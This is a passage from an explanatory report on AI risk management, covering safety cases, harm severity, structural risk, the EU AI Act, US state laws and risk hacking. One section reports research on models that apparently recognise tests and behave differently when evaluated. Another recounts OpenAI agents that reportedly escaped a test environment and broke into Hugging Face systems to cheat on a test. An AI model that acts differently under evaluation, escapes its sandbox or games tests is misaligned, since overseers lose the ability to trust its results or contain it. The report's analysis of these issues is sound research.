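If the first three claims are true, the chatbot will cause at most 0.25 serious injuries a year, half the limit in the main claim. The case must also include reasons why the evidence supports each claim, for instance why the test questions resemble the ones users will ask next year. Writing out these reasons lets a critic challenge a particular step.

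Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but criticise how researchers have built them for frontier AI. Besides the heavy reliance on late tests mentioned earlier, they object to missing arguments. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. They also object to proposals for a separate safety case for the early stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at others. Supporters justify safety cases by their use in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if AI developers use the name but not the methods. The result could be "paper safety", a document that serves only to approve a decision someone has already made.

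The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise have a reasonable defence. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework, one of the main early ones, to decisions about release, and said that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Buhl and colleagues, who wrote another, acknowledged that it was still unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like. Somebody has to decide whether to release each model, and even an incomplete argument gives outsiders more to examine than a list of test scores. Feakins and colleagues themselves praise the rigour of the tests and call the work a valuable way of thinking about release. Their criticism seems right about what is missing, but it is a reason to extend these safety cases to the whole life of a system rather than abandon them.

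Ziosi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about safety cases. Engineers developed them for mature technology, and they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. No safety case can rule out a hazard that nobody has identified, so a well-organised one could make people too confident. This is a bigger problem for a claim that a general-purpose model won't cause a catastrophe than for a claim about wrong doses, where the company can describe the harm and measure most of the steps.

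Weaknesses that safeguards share could also undermine a safety case. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer reduces the risk that a model will help with weapons by training it on human feedback, then adds guardrails, and then uses another training method to reduce the remaining risk. They don't examine whether the three safeguards would fail on the same requests. In a theoretical comparison of seven techniques for making AI behave as intended, Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that would defeat one would also defeat others. If so, a developer who multiplied the separate failure rates of such safeguards would underestimate the remaining risk, perhaps by a large factor.

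## Which AI harms do not fit the chain from hazard to harm?

The chain from hazard to harm works well for a chatbot that gives wrong doses. Doctors can recognise a poisoning and judge its severity. The poisoning follows from an identifiable event, somebody taking the wrong dose. The hazard also stays much the same while engineers work on it, because the chatbot doesn't adapt to evade a new filter. Some other harms from AI lack one or more of these features.

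### Severity without a common unit

Money is a common unit for comparing different kinds of harm. Gasiola and colleagues accept it as a measure of interference with property or the freedom to run a business, but not of interference with freedom of expression. When the European Commission assessed the likely effects of its AI Act, it concluded that it could not put a monetary value on the effects on fundamental rights.

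Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking interferences by severity instead. Researchers can base this ranking partly on court decisions. When a court decides that one person's privacy outweighs a company's freedom to do business, it puts one interest above another, and researchers can piece together an order from many such decisions.

How far a ranking helps depends on the choice. FRA (2025), the EU's agency for fundamental rights, singles out decisions about who receives public benefits as an area where AI can profoundly affect rights. Suppose a city is choosing between three AI systems to process 100,000 benefit claims a year, and expects these mistakes:

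| Mistake, from least to most severe | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment a month late | 900 | 700 | 300 |
| Wrongful refusal | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| False accusation of fraud | 20 | 10 | 40 |

System B is better than System A however the city weighs the mistakes, because it makes fewer of every kind. The ranking can't settle the choice between B and C. Some researchers use a scale on which each step counts several times as much as the one below. If each step counts four times as much, B's mistakes score 1,660 and C's score 1,340, so the city should choose C. If each step counts ten times as much, B's score 3,700 and C's score 5,300, so B is the better choice. The multiplier is a judgement about how much worse a false accusation is than a refusal, and the city should publish it so that claimants can dispute it.

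### Can a right be treated as a risk?

The legal scholar Karen Yeung has a more basic objection, that rights mark moral boundaries and any unjustified interference with a right is a serious wrong. Secretly recording a family for a year is worse than recording it for an hour, but this doesn't make the hour a small risk that a company may take if the benefits are large enough.

In their chapter *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung (2025) seriously doubt that a general technical standard could quantify interference with a right. Inspectors can observe and measure the dangers of chemicals and machinery, but whether somebody has interfered with a right depends on the scope of that right and the particular circumstances.

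Gasiola and colleagues reply that rights and risk can be reconciled. Unless regulators intervene in every AI system, they need a way to decide which systems require intervention, and how much. Sorting by risk can still respect moral boundaries if regulators consider severity first. They would then treat an interference with the core of a right as outweighing any purpose the system serves, and weigh lesser interferences against that purpose. However, Gasiola and colleagues would let regulators put even a severe interference in a less strictly regulated category if it is very unlikely.

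That seems reasonable for mistakes. Every criminal court has some chance of imprisoning an innocent person, and no society has closed its courts for that reason. It is much less reasonable when a company intends the interference. If a company plans to record every conversation in its customers' homes to sell advertising, the interference is certain, and calling it a risk makes a decision sound like an accident. Yeung also accepts risk assessment when it is unclear whether a practice would violate a right, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

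### Harm that leaves no trace

When a company exposes someone's private data, that person may suffer no injury or financial loss. Gasiola and colleagues note that the harm may instead be a loss of control over one's life, fear of future misuse, or a change in personal choices. Someone may stop looking up an illness online because a company might be watching, and there would be no record of the searches they didn't make.

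Monitoring a whole population can reveal harms that no individual could notice. Suppose the city's system refuses 10% of the 95,000 claims from the majority and 13% of the 5,000 claims from an ethnic minority. The minority receives 650 refusals, but would receive 500 at the majority's rate. A claimant can't tell from a refusal letter that anything is wrong. However, chance alone would almost never produce such a large gap, so the city has good reason to investigate.

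The comparison doesn't show which refusals were wrong or whether the gap has a legitimate cause. It also requires the city to record claimants' ethnicity, which is sensitive information. Because it relies on recorded outcomes, it wouldn't detect the abandoned searches. A survey might, if people were willing to disclose what they had been afraid to look up.

### Harm from many small effects

Gasiola and colleagues point out that a single social media post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, while thousands of posts together could affect it a lot. Harm that builds up this way is hard to fit into the chain from hazard to harm.

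Suppose five companies each run a video app that uses AI to choose the next clip, and a typical teenager spends 40 minutes a day on each app, or 200 minutes in total. Suppose also that teenagers' health suffers once the total exceeds 180 minutes.

No single clip causes the harm, because a teenager who skipped any one of them would be just as unwell. Estimating the probability of harm per clip therefore makes little sense, but an analyst can instead estimate how likely a teenager is to become ill during a year of heavy use. Doctors assess the risk of smoking similarly, since they can't blame a cancer on one particular cigarette.

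The chain from hazard to harm can miss a harm that several products cause together when each company assesses only its own. If teenagers become ill from spending 200 minutes a day on five apps, 40 minutes on each, every company can truthfully report that its app is harmless on its own, because 40 minutes a day would harm nobody. If one company halves the time teenagers spend on its app, and they spend 15 of the 20 minutes saved on the other four, their total falls only to 195 minutes. The company loses half of its viewing time without preventing any illness. If all five companies halved their viewing time together, the total would fall to 100 minutes.

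In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) call this kind of risk structural. They argue that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm, such as a faulty system or a malicious user. In many situations, changing what one person or company does would hardly change the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

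Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear war. Countries deter attacks partly by keeping missiles on submarines that an enemy can't find. If AI made submarines easier to track, a government in a crisis might feel pressure to strike before it lost its own. The fighting might not involve any AI system, so an investigator looking for a malfunction or for someone who misused AI could find neither. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

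They also apply the idea to the crash in Tempe. They blamed pressure on Uber's engineers to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit, but they wrote before the NTSB had finished its investigation. The NTSB later gave a technical reason for switching off Volvo's emergency braking, though commercial pressure could still help explain why Uber kept testing with so few barriers.

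The best remedy is a rule that binds all the competitors. STPA, which can handle accidents in which no part fails, could map the other companies and the regulator, but one company's analysts couldn't make its competitors change. A national regulator could, but no equivalent authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what an international agreement would need: a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, a way to monitor them, and the political means to punish violations. They point out that governments have reached such agreements before, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

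### Harm that weakens a whole society

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) applies similar reasoning to human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" path to such a catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover until one further shock causes its collapse. People usually imagine a sudden catastrophe instead, such as an AI system far more intelligent than humans taking control.

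In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, AI has for years contributed to propaganda, hacking, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

An ordinary risk model could include the attack on the power grids, but it might badly underestimate the consequences. Suppose such an attack would have a 1% chance of causing a collapse in a healthy society, and that each of the five earlier problems doubles this chance. Five agencies each study one problem and assume that the other four don't exist, so each reports a rise from 1% to 2%. Adding the five increases to the original 1% gives 6%, but the true chance is 1% × 2⁵, or 32%.

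Kasirzadeh similarly warns that separate frameworks for social and catastrophic risks leave gaps in which risks can build up unnoticed. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one part of society and share their data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. The proposal also includes central oversight of the development of the most advanced AI.

One objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the interactions are real, and that recognising them helps people decide what to monitor. This is a persuasive case for sharing data, since a network could detect several problems getting worse at once, but it is less persuasive as a way to estimate risk. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the threshold beyond which a society would collapse, and the 2040 scenario isn't evidence that the problems would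 multiply each other's effects. If the effects only added up, 6% would be right. Financial regulators can learn from past banking crises, but there are no past collapses caused by AI to learn from.

### Attackers who change tactics

A safeguard against criminals can make them switch to another method. Suppose 100 criminals a year each try to get into a hospital's network by whichever method works best. As in the earlier hospital example, the password trick works 20% of the time and the software attack 10%, so all of them use the password trick and 20 succeed.

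The hospital then installs an email filter that cuts the success rate of the password trick to 2%. This gives the criminals a reason to switch to the software attack, and if they do, 10 succeed. The filter then cuts the number of break-ins by half, from 20 to 10, and even a perfect filter would still leave 10. A calculation that assumed the criminals would carry on as before would have predicted only two break-ins, a cut of 90%.

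The hospital can estimate the risk better by working out what attackers would do next and calculating the risk as if they had already done it. It can also hire testers who change methods whenever a safeguard stops them. In this case, the testers would soon show that the hospital also needs to update its software. But they can't try methods they haven't thought of, so the hospital needs to revise its estimate when real attackers find a new method.

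### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of such detection by comparing the internal signals of six models with published weights as they read messages from real users and questions from an honesty test. In every model, they found a signal that, given one prompt of each kind, would identify the test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

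The models rarely mentioned being tested. An AI judge found no such mention in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The strength of the internal signal did not reliably predict which answers would mention a test, so a developer who only searches the answers for such remarks could miss many cases. The signal may also reflect differences in subject and style between test questions and ordinary messages, which makes it weaker evidence that a model recognized a test.

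A model's recognition that it is being tested affects the risk estimate only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about a test in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another experiment, on models with published weights, similar changes had little or no effect on the answers. The effect may also depend on the kind of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that the model Qwen3-32B refused requests less often when it took them for tests of its capabilities.

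If a model does behave better during tests, clean results become much less informative. Suppose it recognises a share q of the tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the remaining tests reveal anything about its behaviour in real use, so for n clean tests the rule of three gives an upper bound of

3 / (n × (1 − q)).

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 clean tests as tests, only the other 300 count as evidence, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A model that misbehaved in 1 in 1,000 real conversations would then have a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, compared with 5% if it recognised none. If it recognised every test, no number of clean results would set an upper bound.

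Developers can't simply correct for this, because they don't know q. The 70% figure from Heidari and colleagues can't be used for q, since it measures how well researchers could separate the prompts, not how often a model acts on the difference. A test can also overstate how often a model would comply in real use, if the model complies more readily because it thinks someone is testing its capabilities.

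One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, for instance by basing them on real conversations. Another is to interfere with the model's ability to recognise them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, and Heidari and colleagues found that strong adjustments could make a model return empty answers.

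The tests may sometimes be too unreliable to use. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often said that it was being tested. This left the developer without an estimate, which is better than a misleadingly low one. Monitoring real use can provide evidence later, but if a harm would be catastrophic the first time it happened, developers need safeguards that work even if the model behaves badly.

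### Who is missing from the language of risk?

In September 2026, when warnings about losing control of AI dominated the news, Domino and Weedon (2026) asked in *Who Is AI Risk For?* what AI was already doing to people and their rights. They argue that much of the discussion treats risk as an objective property of AI models, which leads people to look for technical fixes and pay less attention to who is responsible and what the injured are owed.

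In one example, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on a test. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". But an independent investigation found that several human decisions about the experiment had contributed to the incident, even though the investigation did not examine governance. OpenAI also acknowledged that, months earlier, one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment accessing the internet.

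This criticism applies more to how people use the word "risk" than to the definition used here, which is about harm to people. But even careful risk management can overlook people. Ziosi and colleagues note that the planning stage determines which effects receive attention and which groups the team consults. Before the EU proposed its AI Act, the campaign group Access Now objected that rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". A company that estimates only the harm to other people can still weigh its own interests when it decides how much risk is acceptable.

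A risk estimate also doesn't entitle the people it counts to any remedy. If the city decides to accept up to 10 false accusations of fraud a year and makes nine, it has met its criterion. The nine people falsely accused still need a way to clear their names, and perhaps compensation.

A human rights impact assessment addresses some of this by starting with the people a system will affect. The assessor asks which of their rights the system might interfere with, whether the interference would be justified, and how people could challenge a decision. The city's claimants might explain that getting a payment a month late can lead to eviction. That could move late payments from the bottom of the severity ranking to the top, and change which system the city should buy.

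The assessment doesn't provide a common unit of severity, and it is harder to do for a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know whom it will affect. It can also become a formality. Smuha and Yeung expect this of the assessments the AI Act requires, partly because officials plan to provide an automated tool to simplify them. Consulting claimants will protect them only if the city is willing to change the system, or do without it, in response.

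## What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires risk management for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The benefits system in the previous section would be one of them. Most of the legal duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, rather than on the city that uses it. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and three American states have passed laws for the companies that develop the most advanced ones. None of these laws sets a numerical limit on how much risk is acceptable.

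### Article 9 of the AI Act

The current text of the main duty, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to manage risk continuously throughout a system's life, document the process and review it regularly.

The provider has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it as intended. For a benefits system, false accusations of fraud are clearly foreseeable. This duty does not at first cover risks that no competent team could have expected, but the provider must also collect data once the system is in use and evaluate any new risks the data reveal.

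The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, officials might use the system's fraud scores to decide which families social workers should visit. The Act is less clear about whether the provider must reduce the risks from misuse. One clause requires safeguards against the risks of intended use and doesn't mention misuse, but a later clause requires the provider to reduce all the risks it has evaluated, including those from misuse. The broader reading seems right, because there would be little point in evaluating misuse and then ignoring it. However, under *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, providers don't have to give a system extra training to address foreseeable misuse, although the Act encourages them to consider doing so.

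Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. The provider can't reopen an appeals office that the city closes, but it can warn the city that claimants need a way to appeal. The limit probably excludes most structural risks, because no single company can do much about them.

Before selling the system, the provider has to test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Suppose it sets a threshold of at most 1 false accusation per 5,000 claims. By the rule of three, it would have to test 15,000 claims without a false accusation to be 95% confident that the system meets the threshold. But Article 9 doesn't require any particular level of confidence, so a provider might test 500 claims, find no false accusations and report that the system had met the threshold.

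The order of safeguards is much the same as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, except that the provider has to reduce risks through design only as far as technically feasible. The provider also has to consider what users are likely to know, whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable people, and how the Act's requirements affect one another. For instance, detailed logs can show why the system flagged somebody for fraud, but they also contain private information that could leak.

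Finally, the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who makes this judgement. In practice the provider makes it first, and an authority may dispute it later.

Lawyers have also disagreed about how much providers should have to reduce risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) considered an earlier draft's requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" unworkable. They contrasted it with the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis.

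The final wording, "in as far as technically feasible", has a similar problem. Suppose a second model could check every accusation of fraud, at a cost of €5 million a year, and would prevent one false accusation a year. The check is technically feasible, so a strict reading would require it. Under the British rule for nuclear sites, a company that valued preventing a false accusation at €50,000 and applied a factor of 10 would have to spend at most €500,000 to prevent it. Article 9 also mentions "an appropriate balance" between measures, so a court might allow providers to consider cost. Until a court decides, providers can't be sure how much they have to spend on safety.

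### When Article 9 applies

Article 9 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed it:

| High-risk system | Examples | Article 9 applies from |
|---|---|---|
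| Stand-alone | Systems for hiring, education, credit or public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into a product under EU safety law | Medical devices, toys | 2 August 2028 |
| On the market before the relevant date | Any of the above | The first significant change to its design |
| On the market before the relevant date, for use by public authorities | The city's benefits system | 2 August 2030, or an earlier significant change |

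The exemption for existing systems covers a whole type and model, not just the copies already sold. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to private employers for years without meeting Article 9. Companies update AI systems often, so many exemptions may not last long. But the rule gives a company a reason not to redesign an old system, even if the redesign would make it safer.

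The regulation also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of Article 9. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to EU machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A provider can also decide that a system in one of the listed areas isn't high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Cooley reports that the Commission wanted to drop the registration, but Parliament and the national governments kept a simplified version. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so a system that scores benefit claimants for fraud would remain high-risk.

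### The draft standard

Article 9 leaves out most of the practical detail. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, published in May 2026, sets out a procedure for applying it. Management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the provider uses that policy to write acceptance criteria for individual risks and for the overall residual risk. The provider then follows the steps described earlier, from identifying hazards to monitoring after release, and keeps the records in a risk management file.

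The draft requires objective acceptance criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, takes the same approach. This is understandable, since one figure could hardly suit both a toy and a system that marks exams. But two providers of benefits systems could both follow the procedure even if one accepted 10 false accusations a year and the other accepted 1,000. Annexes discuss criteria for interference with fundamental rights and the evidence behind criteria, but they are informative, so providers don't have to follow them.

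Providers will not have to use the finished standard, but they will have a strong reason to. The European Commission explained in its request for the AI standards that a system meeting a standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

prEN 18228 doesn't have that status yet. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from Europe's trade union confederation, reports that the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. A public enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC forecast publication for 30 March 2027, about eight months before Article 9 first applies. The Greek standards body took comments on the draft until 30 June, while CEN-CENELEC's German member took them from 11 September to 11 November. A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further ahead. According to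 Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

Some objections to the draft standard prEN 18228 may come too late to affect its first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the drafters of AI standards skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive, and deal with comments in the next version. If they do this with prEN 18228, providers could be relying on risk acceptance rules that civil rights groups had already criticised. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness from the standards bodies. That seems particularly important for a standard that deals with how much interference with people's rights is acceptable.

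### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Frontier models come under separate rules on systemic risk, which is the risk that the most capable general-purpose models could cause widespread, serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

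A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios for each one they identify.

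They then gather outside information, test the model, build risk models, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". Independent evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, developers define and justify risk tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities. They must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards work less well than expected. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must not go ahead until they have reduced it, and they may have to restrict or withdraw a model already in use. This is stricter than many of the capability thresholds described earlier, which had no safety margin, although developers still choose the tiers.

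The code also requires developers to divide responsibility for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee the risk, the managers whose work creates it would own it, a central risk team would support and monitor them, and internal auditors would provide assurance. This should make it harder for the people who most want to release a model to be the only ones judging its risk.

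Developers can rely on the code to show how they meet their duties under the Act, and those who haven't signed it can show this in other ways. The European Union notes in the July regulation that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity, so signing the code doesn't prove that a developer complies with the Act.

### What the Commission can enforce

Developers of general-purpose models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

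The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, including many chatbots whose makers developed the underlying model. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the Office's powers over these systems to those of competition regulators. The Office can carry out inspections, make a company's promises binding, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which would be €5 million a day for the same company. It can't use these powers to enforce Article 9 until December 2027, when that article starts to apply.

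However, one form of risk management is already enforceable. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, and also general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider therefore has to anticipate misuse, add safeguards, and correct those safeguards when users get around them.

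### Three American state laws

The American laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Serious injuries to 60 people in separate chatbot incidents wouldn't meet this definition.

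| What SB 53 requires of large developers | Kind of duty |
|---|---|
| Write a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Managing risk |
| Publish the framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of the risk assessment | Publishing |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Reporting |
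| Send the state regular summaries of the risk from using models inside the company | Reporting |

SB 53 requires the framework to cover certain subjects, such as capability thresholds and safeguards, but doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. A company that set a very high threshold and kept to it would comply. Outsiders can at least criticise the published threshold, and California can fine a company that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation, roughly a thousandth of the EU fine in the example above.

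New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This direct but vague limit on risk was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

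Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can find out whether a company has kept its promises, which the public usually can't. But if the audit covers only those promises, a company that has promised very little can pass easily.

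### Risk hacking

The AI Act doesn't specify how to measure the probability and severity of harm or how to combine them. This allows risk hacking, in which a company picks the interpretation of risk that suits it.

Suppose a provider tests its benefits system and finds no false accusations of fraud. It could use the observed rate, which is zero. It could instead assume that every error rate was equally plausible before the tests, in which case the average estimate after n clean tests is 1/(n + 2). A cautious provider could use the 95% upper bound of about 3/n. For a city with 100,000 claims a year, the three readings give very different forecasts:

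| Estimate used | False accusations a year, after 500 clean tests | After 50 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | 0 |
| Average estimate | 200 | 1,900 |
| 95% upper bound | 600 | 6,000 |

Requiring providers to report the upper bound rather than the observed rate gives them a reason to test more, because each test that finds no problem lowers the bound.

A low estimate of risk is especially useful to a provider when it decides whether its system is high-risk, because it can avoid Article 9 if the system is not classed that way. FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), based on interviews with developers, sellers and users, warns that the Act's broad definitions could create such loopholes.

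If an authority asked for estimates under several readings, as Gasiola and colleagues recommend, it would see all three rows of the table instead of only the zeros. The Commission could also narrow the choice of readings. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These should help with classification, but providers also need guidance on how to estimate risk under Article 9.

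A stronger remedy would be to have an outside body check that the system complies with the Act. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, the Act can currently require this only for biometric ones, such as face recognition. Extending the requirement to benefits and hiring systems would make risk hacking harder, though an assessor whom the provider chooses and pays may also hesitate to give bad news.

There is a good case for leaving most of the assessment with providers. They know how they built the system and can change it while design changes are still cheap. An outsider who arrives just before release can do little except approve or reject the system. Many national authorities started late and may not have enough experts to assess every system. Outside assessments would also cost small companies proportionately more. Gasiola and colleagues accept that no single reading of probability suits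 every case.

These are reasons to let providers do the work, but not to let them choose the method after seeing the results. An authority could require every provider of a benefits system to report the number of tests it ran and the 95% upper bound on total false accusations per year. It could do this without knowing the system as well as the provider does. The authority would still have to inspect the test cases, because a provider could lower the bound by choosing thousands of easy ones.

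## Does risk management prevent harm in practice?

The laws in the previous section are based on the assumption that companies which manage risk carefully cause less harm. This is hard to check because prevented accidents leave no record. Researchers can compare accident rates before and after an industry adopts formal risk management, and investigators can examine after a disaster whether the method failed or people failed to use it properly. Frontier AI is too new to have useful accident rates, but investigators can study several incidents from 2026.

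### Aviation, nuclear power and chemicals

The clearest figures come from aviation. In the late 1990s the US government, airlines and manufacturers formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years. Its members studied accident records, worked out which hazards killed the most people, and agreed on safeguards against them, such as equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into a hillside. According to the Federal Aviation Administration, the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

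The team's work was not the only reason flying became safer. The FAA also mentions newer aircraft and new regulations, and flying had been getting safer for decades. Nobody can observe how safe US flying would have become if airlines had carried on as before. The effect is easier to see for a single hazard. Crashes in which pilots flew a working airliner into the ground used to be one of the main causes of airline deaths, and they became rare as airlines installed the warning equipment.

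Severe accidents at nuclear plants are too rare for a comparison like this, but one shows how a good analysis can fail to prevent harm. In 1975, researchers working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk from reactors. They found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe bursts that regulators had concentrated on. The industry did little about these findings, and four years later a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused the Three Mile Island accident.

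The evidence from chemical plants is also hard to interpret. Since 1992, US law has required plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards, and HAZOP is one of the accepted methods. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery, which was subject to that law. So the law doesn't guarantee safety, but nobody can count the explosions it may have prevented.

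### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, that fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, says that BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but it "missed the key dangers", according to a passage reprinted in the London Review of Books.

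Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than people thought. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year (an invented figure), then by the rule of three, 30 years without a fatal fire of this kind would show only that such fires probably happened less than once per 100,000 hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure of an airliner is 10,000 times stricter. The consultancy Risktec also notes in *The folly of 'paper safety'* that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

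The inquiry faulted the people who wrote the safety case more than the idea of having one. They expected to find the aircraft safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks, and that the aircraft would not have been lost. This may be too confident, since the inquiry had the advantage of hindsight, but an ordinary FMEA should find a hazard like a hot pipe near a possible fuel leak.

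### How OpenAI decides to accept a risk

Frontier developers now publish their own risk management procedures. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice. The risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon shows how OpenAI's procedure works.

OpenAI first identifies risks of severe harm, using thresholds for deaths and damage close to those in SB 53. It draws on its own research and on advice from outside experts and governments. It currently covers the same four categories of risk that the EU code requires, one of which includes biological weapons. OpenAI then develops scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

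In the analysis, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the categories. It is still working out how to do this for harmful manipulation, and thinks that monitoring after release will often be more useful there than tests beforehand. Where practicable, it expresses its estimates as tiers of ability:

| Tier | What the model can do for someone seeking a biological or chemical weapon |
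|---|---|
| 1 | Offer little more than public sources do, or give experts minor help |
| 2 | Give a beginner with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| 3 | Enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people |

OpenAI measures the help in tier 2 against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem described earlier.

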